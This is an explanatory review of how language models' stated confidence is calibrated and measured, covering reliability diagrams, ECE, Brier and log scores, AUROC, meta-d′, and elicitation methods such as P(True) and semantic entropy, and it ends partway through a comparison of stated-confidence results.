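# Calibration of language models' confidence: how it is measured and improved, and when a stated confidence is useful evidence

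## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model's false answers often read as fluently as its true ones, so researchers also ask the model how likely each answer is to be right. The reply is the model's stated confidence, which may be a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the share of answers that are right, measured over many answers. The idea comes largely from weather forecasting, where forecasters have long given a percentage chance of rain.

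### One answer and many

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The calibration test prompts a model for its best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Suppose a model answers "Michio Sugeno" with 80% confidence.

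The reference answer is Michio Sugeno, so the model is right about the award. But we can't tell from this one answer whether 80% was the right confidence. The name would be just as correct if the model had said 60% or 99%, and a wrong name would also have been consistent with 80%, since answers given at that confidence should be wrong about one time in five.

To judge the number, an evaluator has to gather all the answers to which the model attached 80% and count the correct ones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the rule in its usual form: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence:

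P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Real tests can only check this condition approximately, because no finite set of answers covers every value of p. The number of correct answers also varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten independent answers at 80%, anything from six to ten correct is unsurprising. With a hundred such answers, the number correct falls between 72 and 88 about 95% of the time. The exceptions are 0% and 100%, where a single correct answer at 0% or a single wrong answer at 100% is enough to show that the model is not perfectly calibrated.

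A larger set of answers can show clearly that a model is not calibrated. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's stated chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the model settled only nine of the conjectures, or about 10%. If the stated probabilities had been correct and the outcomes independent, the probability of nine or fewer successes would have been about 10⁻²⁴. Conjectures from one field are probably not independent, so this figure overstates the evidence against calibration, but no plausible correction would make the 0.617 average consistent with the results.

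Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the result also depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose a model's 80% answers are right 95% of the time in geography and 65% of the time in sport. On a test with equal numbers of each, it looks perfectly calibrated, but a user who asks only about sport will find it badly overconfident. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions. In the philosophy of probability, *The calibration question* (1984) had already taken a related view, treating calibration as a property of an assessor's entire body of opinion rather than of an opinion about a particular event.

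### Accuracy, discrimination and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model that states 30% confidence in every answer and gets 30% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random. It used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. High accuracy tends to improve this score, so the most accurate model had an advantage but still did not come first.

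Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low it is overall. A model that always writes "30%" has no discrimination, because it gives right and wrong answers the same number. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) describes a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as his forecast every day. He is well calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

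The reverse also happens, and the conjecture study is an example. Its results by level of confidence were:

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The stated probability is far too high in every row, but the share solved rises with it, except in the last row, which has only one problem. The usual measure of this ordering is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance. Here it was 0.714, which is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that AUROC does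 not depend on calibration. Halving every stated probability, for example, would leave the order unchanged. A mathematician could still use the ranking to choose which problems to give the model, but the model would fail more often than not on problems where it stated a probability in the 0.8s.

A model's stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, estimate internal uncertainty by drawing further answers to the same question and checking how many contradict the first. In their thought experiment, a model whose training data include conspiracy material may give the same false answer every time. Adding "I am certain" to that answer would be faithful but badly calibrated, while adding "I'm really not sure"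 would be closer to calibrated but would misrepresent the model's internal uncertainty.

Yona and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is often the better target. They argue that calibration requires a model to distinguish its true assertions from its false ones, and that a model that can't do this would have to hedge them all equally, which would give the user no information. Faithfulness depends instead on the model's internal uncertainty, which they say is in principle always available to it. This argument is persuasive about what training can hope to achieve. But faithfulness is less useful to a reader who wants to know whether an answer is true, because a confident mistake is just as misleading when the model reports its confidence faithfully.

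Current models have trouble with faithfulness even if we allow them to use words like "perhaps" differently from English speakers, provided they do so consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the internal confidence of the sentences that contained it, again measured from repeated answers, and used that average to predict internal confidence on new questions. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. For most models, the order of phrases by confidence stayed roughly the same from task to task, but for many of them much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences.

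### Tokens, probabilities and training

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or one or two digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The token probability of a piece of text is the probability the model assigns to that text while generating it.

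Sometimes a token probability can serve directly as a confidence. In one format that Kadavath and colleagues use, the question is who was the first president of the United States, and the choices are (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The answer is a single letter, so the probability of "B" is the probability of Washington. Open questions are harder. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of one answer is split among several wordings. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only about 0.35. Researchers can get round both problems by asking the same question many times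 and measuring sampling agreement, which is the share of the answers that have the same meaning.

A stated confidence is a third quantity, distinct from the probability the model assigns to its answer and the share of repeated answers that match it. When a model writes "80%", the characters "80" are tokens like any others, with their own probabilities. Nothing in the generation process forces the stated number to agree with either of the other two quantities. Any agreement has to come from training, and only measurement can establish it.

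Language models are trained in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but is not trained to be helpful. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes further training in prediction, on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The reward may be based on human preferences or on a check of whether the answer is correct, as with a mathematics problem. The latter is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

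Much recent post-training produces reasoning models, which write out lengthy working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A base model asked for an immediate answer may already have a settled probability distribution over the possible answers, but a reasoning model working on a hard problem generally doesn't have one until it finishes its chain of thought.

### Uncertainty about the world and about an answer

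A model asked for the probability that a fair coin will land heads should answer 50%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses this case to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and which more information can't reduce. If the model is then asked how sure it is that 50% is the right answer, it should say something near 100%, because this second number describes its confidence in the answer rather than the chance of heads.

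By contrast, nothing about the Rosenblatt award is random, since the committee made its choice years ago. An 80% here can only express a lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty, which checking the list of winners would remove. (Yona and colleagues use the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" the other way round.) The distinction between the two is also less firm than the names suggest. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observes that in many cases aleatoric uncertainty is defined by what somebody has chosen not to predict. For example, tomorrow's rain looks much more like chance to someone with only a calendar than to someone with satellite data.

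Kadavath and colleagues also distinguish judging whether a proposed answer is true, which is a question about the world even if the model proposed the answer, from predicting whether the model will be able to answer at all, which is a question about the model. They trained models to make the second kind of prediction. A good score on this task does not by itself establish self-knowledge because, as they caution, a model might merely have learned which questions are hard for everyone.

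### From weather forecasts to language models

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) of the United States Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score. Under this score, forecasters gain nothing by "playing the system" and stating something other than what they believe. Brier also compared 85 forecasts with what happened and found that the forecaster's scale needed adjusting. He added that a good match would not be enough to make forecasts useful, because it also matters how often the forecaster can commit to values near 0% or 100%, which a forecaster who always gives the average never does.

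By the late 1970s Murphy and Winkler had shown that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. In his work on the theory, Dawid pointed out that checking calibration requires only forecasts and outcomes, not a "true" probability of rain. He then proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must expect to be well calibrated in the long run. Dawid regarded this as an embarrassment for the theory, because such a forecaster would have to dismiss any evidence of his own miscalibration, however strong. A forecaster's confidence in his own calibration is therefore no substitute for someone else checking his forecasts against outcomes.

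Calibration became a concern in computing with neural networks. A 2005 study found that the small networks then in use were typically well calibrated on two-way classification tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on a standard set of images. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, and that this extra confidence is not justified on new images. In one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

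Language models at first appeared to reverse the trend. Kadavath and colleagues used token probabilities to measure confidence on multiple-choice questions, and found that calibration improved as their models grew, up to the largest, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Wei and colleagues instead asked assistants from 2024 to write down their confidence as a percentage. Answers with higher percentages were correct more often, but the models consistently overstated their confidence.

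A percentage that is too high can still be informative. If it rains on only 20% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, Dawid mentions the common suggestion of treating his 30% as 20%. This correction works as long as the forecaster keeps erring in the same way. A language model may not, because a change of subject, prompt or training may change how its stated confidence relates to its accuracy. The model may also have learned "80%" as a stock phrase from its training text, with no link to how likely this particular answer is to be right.

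## How is the match between confidence and accuracy scored?

The usual scores are all calculated from the confidence a model gave each answer and whether that answer was right. But they use this information differently, so they can rank the same models differently. As an example, suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right.

- Model A gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and three of them are right. It gives the other five 0.6, and three of those are right too.
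- Model B gives all ten answers 0.6.
- Model C gives five answers 0.8, and four of them are right. It gives the other five 0.4, and two of those are right.

Ten answers would be far too few for a real test, but they keep the arithmetic short.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator groups the answers by confidence and plots the share that are right in each group against the group's average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Model A has one point on the diagonal, at 0.6 confidence, and one well below it, at 0.9, because only 60% of the answers in that group are right. Model B's one point and Model C's two points are all on the diagonal. The points don't show how many answers are in each group,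 so Nakkiran and colleagues add a histogram of the confidences and a cross marking the overall average confidence and accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, aₖ the share of those answers that are right and cₖ their average confidence. Model A's answers at 0.9 have a gap of 0.3 and make up half the total, while its answers at 0.6 have no gap, so its ECE is 0.15. Models B and C both have an ECE of 0.

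This tie is a problem because Model C's confidence helps a user choose which answers to trust, while Model B gives the same number every time, like Dawid's forecaster.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score skips the grouping and compares each confidence directly with its outcome. If qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then:

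Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Model A scores 0.285, Model B 0.24 and Model C 0.20, so this score does separate B from C.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The proof takes two lines. Suppose the true probability is p and the model states q. Then:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
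= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term by changing q, and the first term is smallest when q = p.

Some reasonable-looking scores reward overstated confidence. One example is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring, where lower is better. A model with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.32 on average if it stated 0.8, but 0.20 if it stated 1.0.

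The log score is the other common proper rule. It takes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and averages the negative logarithm:

log score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

With natural logarithms, Model A scores 0.83, Model B 0.67 and Model C 0.59, the same order as before. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the log score. At 0.9999, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, but the log penalty doubles to 9.2, and at 1 it is infinite. Language models often write "100%", so anyone who uses the log score on stated confidence has to cap the values first, and the result then depends partly on the cap. The Brier score needs no cap, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a training reward as well as a test.

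### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

In 1973 Murphy, the meteorologist who studied weather forecasters with Winkler, showed that the Brier score combines three quantities. The algebra from the proof above is enough to derive them. In a group where every answer has confidence cₖ and a share aₖ are right, the mean squared difference is (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Averaged over all the groups, the second part equals a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, minus the variance of the group accuracies around a. This gives:

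Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
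|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.045 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.285 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, so its reliability term is zero. Its resolution is also zero, because it has only one group, whose accuracy is the overall accuracy. Model A uses two confidence levels but also has no resolution, because its answers at 0.9 and 0.6 are right equally often. Model C does have resolution, because its accuracy differs between its two levels.

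Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found something close to Model B in practice. They compared stated confidence with sampling agreement in small Qwen2.5 models, using the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. With ten groups, stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.033 against 0.068, so anyone choosing by ECE alone would have preferred it. But it was the less informative measure, with a resolution of 0.032 against 0.064 and a worse Brier score, at 0.171 against 0.147. A constant confidence of 28% would have had a Brier score of about 0.202. Stated confidence had a low ECE because its values clustered near the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration.

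Because of the uncertainty term, a Brier score also means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and always states 0.95 scores 0.0475, far better than Model C, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### AUROC

AUROC measures only that separation. As a formula:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(tie)

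Model C has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Models A and B both get 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can be perfect even when the numbers are badly wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who gets 60% of a quiz right and states 90% for every correct answer and 80% for every error. Her AUROC is 1 because every correct answer has a higher confidence than every error, but her ECE is 0.38 and her Brier score is 0.262, which is worse than Model B's. This is a weakness of the Brier score as a single summary, because it penalises her heavily for a fault that anyone could correct by reading "90%" as "right" and "80%" as "wrong".

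Damani and colleagues report a less extreme case with a model they trained on questions requiring several steps. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answer had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the measures they compared, but an ECE of 0.36.

### Weaknesses of ECE

Papers report ECE more than any other calibration measure, but its value depends partly on the evaluator's choices, mainly how to group the answers by confidence. Most evaluators divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten or fifteen bins of equal width. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed ECE for one set of confidences under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. The original confidences had a higher ECE than two corrected versions under every rule, so the choice of bins didn't affect that comparison.

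Comparisons between methods with similar ECEs are less reliable, because the gap can depend on the number of bins. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. With 15 bins, the probe's ECE was 0.050, against 0.037 for stated confidence. With ten bins, the figures were 0.034 and 0.033.

Equal-width bins also tend to leave some bins almost empty. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a good model rarely has a confidence below 0.25, according to *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026). That paper instead sorts the answers by confidence and puts an equal number in each bin. This works well for token probabilities, which vary continuously, but less well for stated confidence, which clusters on round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), as cited in Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*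 (2026), more than 78% of replies on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values. Bins with equal numbers of answers then have to split identical confidences between them. The treatment of bin edges also matters. The bins in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) include their upper edge, so 0.9 is grouped with 0.85 rather than 0.95. When a model uses only a few values, it is simpler to give each value its own group, as in the example of Models A, B and C.

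Small samples cause a different error. Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, and ECE counts every gap as positive, so the chance gaps add up instead of canceling out. For a bin of answers at 0.8, the average gap is about 0.10 with ten answers and 0.01 with 1,000. Even if Model C's true chances of being right were exactly 0.8 and 0.4, its ECE on ten questions would be zero only about one time in seven.

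Wide bins have the opposite fault, because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose Model C's results were reversed, so that two of its five answers at 0.8 were right and four of its five at 0.4. With a separate bin for each value, its ECE would be 0.4. With all ten answers in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.6 and ECE would be zero, even though the model would now be more confident, on average, in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The same cancellation can happen in a narrower bin, between answers at 0.81 and 0.89. For this reason, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) treats calibration within bins as a weaker condition than calibration at every level of confidence.

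The number of bins is therefore a compromise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) used simulated data with a known calibration error and found that each sample size has a best number of bins, which grows with the sample. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the bias and the number of bins that minimises it. Following their analysis, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) includes a test that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of answers, which gives ten bins for 1,000 answers and 20 for 8,000. The ECESweep method, as described in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), instead keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

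Other methods don't use bins. A smoothed estimate calculates the gap at each level of confidence from all the nearby answers, giving closer ones more weight, so a tiny change in confidence can't push an answer across a bin boundary. Nakkiran and colleagues score their diagrams with a measure of this kind, SmoothECE. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a function that corrects the model's confidences, then uses the corrections to estimate the error. To estimate the average absolute gap, the function only has to identify correctly, at each level of confidence, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

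These methods make the estimate of calibration error more stable, but they can't break the tie between Models B and C, because both models are calibrated.

### Type-2 signal detection

Psychologists faced a related problem in studying metacognition, a person's ability to judge their own performance. They use tools from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they choose one answer over the other. A type-1 task is a decision about the world, such as whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing, and the type-2 task is to judge whether that decision was right.

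The type-2 analysis treats confidence as a detector of right answers. For any threshold, the hit rate is the share of right answers with confidence at or above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers with confidence at or above it. With a threshold of 0.8, Model C has a hit rate of 4/6 and a false-alarm rate of 1/4. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is AUROC, which is again 0.71 for Model C.

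Besides giving another derivation of AUROC, the theory allows for the difficulty of the task. A person who guesses at random on a two-choice task is right half the time by luck, and has no evidence to tell which guesses were lucky. As the task gets easier, the same evidence supports better judgements of confidence, so AUROC rises even if the person's skill at self-assessment stays the same. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) confirmed this with three large sets of human data, in which AUROC was much higher on easier tasks.

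The standard correction starts with d′, a measure of performance on the type-1 task:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hits and false alarms are those of the original decision, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An ideal observer would base its confidence on all the evidence behind the decision. Researchers calculate the d′ that such an observer would have needed to produce a real subject's confidence ratings, and call this value meta-d′. Dividing meta-d′ by the subject's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 0.7 means that the confidence ratings reflected about 70% of the available evidence. In Rahnev's data, the M-ratio changed far less with difficulty than AUROC did, although it tended to fall slightly on easier tasks.

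*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models classified sentences as positive or negative and as spoken or written, and judged whether a sentence was missing a "the". Each test used at least 10,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model left some evidence unused. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks while its M-ratio did not, which suggests that task difficulty caused the change in AUROC. In one comparison, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on spoken and written ones, but a lower M-ratio.

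Meta-d′ assumes a choice between two options, which limits where the method can be used. Cacioli argues that it breaks down on open questions, where a model can give any answer. Researchers can still do the calculation by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but then d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of results, and their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model's ability. Servajean and Servajean accept that the assumptions may fail on such questions. Since most tests of language models use open questions or more than two options, few published results are suitable for calculating an M-ratio.

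Cacioli's substitute uses information theory to measure the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, then gives the fraction of that uncertainty removed by knowing the model's confidence. It is zero for Models A and B and about 0.13 for Model C. Because Model C is calibrated, this means that its log score is 13% lower than Model B's. Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions, using token probabilities, and found values from 0.15 to 0.30. The measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, so on this evidence AUROC was sufficient for ranking them.

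### What a report of calibration should include

Many reports omit calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public documents for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the check as an illustration, not a complete survey. They want authors to report a calibration score with every benchmark result and to specify which kind of confidence they tested.

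Readers need more than a single score. They need the accuracy, because it determines what a constant guess like Model B's would score. They also need at least one measure of calibration and one of discrimination, the binning rule, and a reliability diagram with the number of answers at each confidence level.

A calibration score should be reported with both its sample size and a margin of error. On their full test set, Ghosh and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence (95% interval 0.024 to 0.061) and 0.043 for sampling agreement (0.035 to 0.061), so the order could easily have been reversed. The two figures also came from different sets of questions, because some answers lacked one of the measures, so they made their main comparison on the 842 questions that had all of them.

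Some replies contain no confidence number that the software can read, and these should be counted separately. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* computes accuracy over all replies but confidence scores only over those with a valid number, which is reasonable as long as readers know how many replies it excludes. If Model A had given no readable number for its two wrong answers at 0.9, its ECE over the other eight would be about 0.04 instead of 0.15. The share of unreadable replies can be very large. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli trained one version of a small model on shuffled confidence values as a control, and the software could read only 66 of its 498 replies to a multiple-choice test. The other trained version had 470 readable replies, and Cacioli warns that the two are not fully comparable.

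Finally, every score depends on a person or program marking the answers correctly. Early versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception across the four models. Cacioli then compared the automatic marking with human judgements. The program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. After he improved the program, the model whose confidence had ranked as most informative dropped to third, and the inverse relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. A further check found that about 18% of the answers the improved program rejected were correct, and that this share varied between models.

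## How do researchers get a confidence estimate out of a model?

Researchers have five main ways to get a confidence for a model's answer, and each can give a different number. Suppose a model has answered "Michio Sugeno" to the SimpleQA question about the 2010 Rosenblatt award. The figures below for this question are only illustrations.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per question | What it measures |
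|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | Token probabilities | None | How likely the model is to write these words |
| Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One short call | How strongly the model favours "True" over "False" for this answer |
| Sampling agreement, semantic entropy | Text only | Several more answers, and a comparison of their meanings | How much the model's answers vary in meaning |
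| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or one more call | The number or phrase the model writes |
| Probe | Internal activations, and a set of marked answers for training | Almost none after training | Whatever in the activations went with right answers during training |

### The probability of the answer's tokens

Suppose a model answers "Michio Sugeno" in four tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.99. Their product is about 0.51. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, many researchers instead use the geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of the product, or about 0.84. Another option is to use only the first token's probability, 0.6. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that correcting for length has had some success in experiments but little theoretical support.

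All three numbers measure how likely the model is to write these words, not how likely the words are to be true. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example of "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false but can have high token probabilities because each word follows naturally from the ones before it.

### Asking whether the answer is true

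Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 paper also introduced a way to use token probabilities on open questions. After the model has answered, the software gives it a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer (such as "Michio Sugeno") and two options, (A) True and (B) False. Without the model having to write anything, the software reads the probability of "(A)" and uses it as the confidence, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). Because "True" is a single option however the model worded its answer, the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer.

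They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school mathematics and programming. For their largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, calibration was poor and P(True) typically stayed close to 0.5. Adding examples (20 in their main tests) improved calibration more than it improved discrimination.

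Results also improved when the prompt first listed five of the model's own answers as "brainstormed ideas" and then asked about one of them. For the award question, the list might contain Sugeno three times and John Hopfield twice, which gives the model some of the information that sampling agreement uses. The improvement was smaller for programs and worked mathematics solutions than for short answers.

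A model may be particularly bad at judging its own answers, because even its wrong answers are plausible by its own estimate. Kadavath and colleagues found some support for this. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model.

### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Suppose the model answers the award question ten times, and seven answers name Sugeno, two name Hopfield and one names Teuvo Kohonen. Sampling agreement for Sugeno is 0.7. To get this count, the software has to treat "Michio Sugeno" and "The award went to Michio Sugeno" as the same answer.

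Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in their main experiments, decides whether it does. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace P(c), and this "discrete" version performed about as well. For the award question, it gives a semantic entropy of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. The value would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed.

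An evaluator can calculate AUROC directly from semantic entropy, but must convert it into a probability of being right before calculating ECE. Semantic entropy also applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. "Sugeno" and "Hopfield", as answers to the same question, both have a semantic entropy of 0.80, but sampling agreement is 0.7 for "Sugeno" and 0.2 for "Hopfield".

The test covered six open models, with 400 questions from each of five question sets and ten sampled answers per question. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.698 for P(True), even with worked examples in the prompt, and 0.691 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning.

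Semantic entropy targets errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one, depending only on the random choice of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method can't detect an error the model repeats every time.

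Grouping by meaning can go wrong too. In one case, some answers gave the full launch date of a television service and others gave only the year. The software put them in different groups, so the model looked uncertain when it was not. Questions with many right answers also cause problems, because a model asked to name any prime number below 208 could give ten different answers and be right every time.

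Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The semantic entropy of these answers separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

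### Stated numbers and phrases

Having a model write down its confidence became practical in 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to do it (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*). They used arithmetic questions because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic differ from a person's, so it could not get the right confidence by imitating people.

GPT-3 answered 100 questions of each type, such as subtractions with a given number of digits. The researchers then labelled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type. If it got 30% of a type right, all 100 answers were labelled 30%, including the correct ones. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of these labelled answers, all to addition and subtraction problems, and tested it on other kinds of problem.

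Lin and colleagues showed that stated confidence could carry over to new kinds of question, but not that it was generally better than token probability. On questions with several right answers, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for the token probability of the answer and 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, token probability did best at 0.104, while stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant at 0.153.

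A year later, chat assistants could state a confidence without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five of them for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. Because most of these assistants did not reveal token probabilities, the paper estimated them from ten repeated answers. What it calls the model's conditional probability is therefore a form of sampling agreement. For ChatGPT, the ECEs were:

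| Questions | Ten repeated answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |

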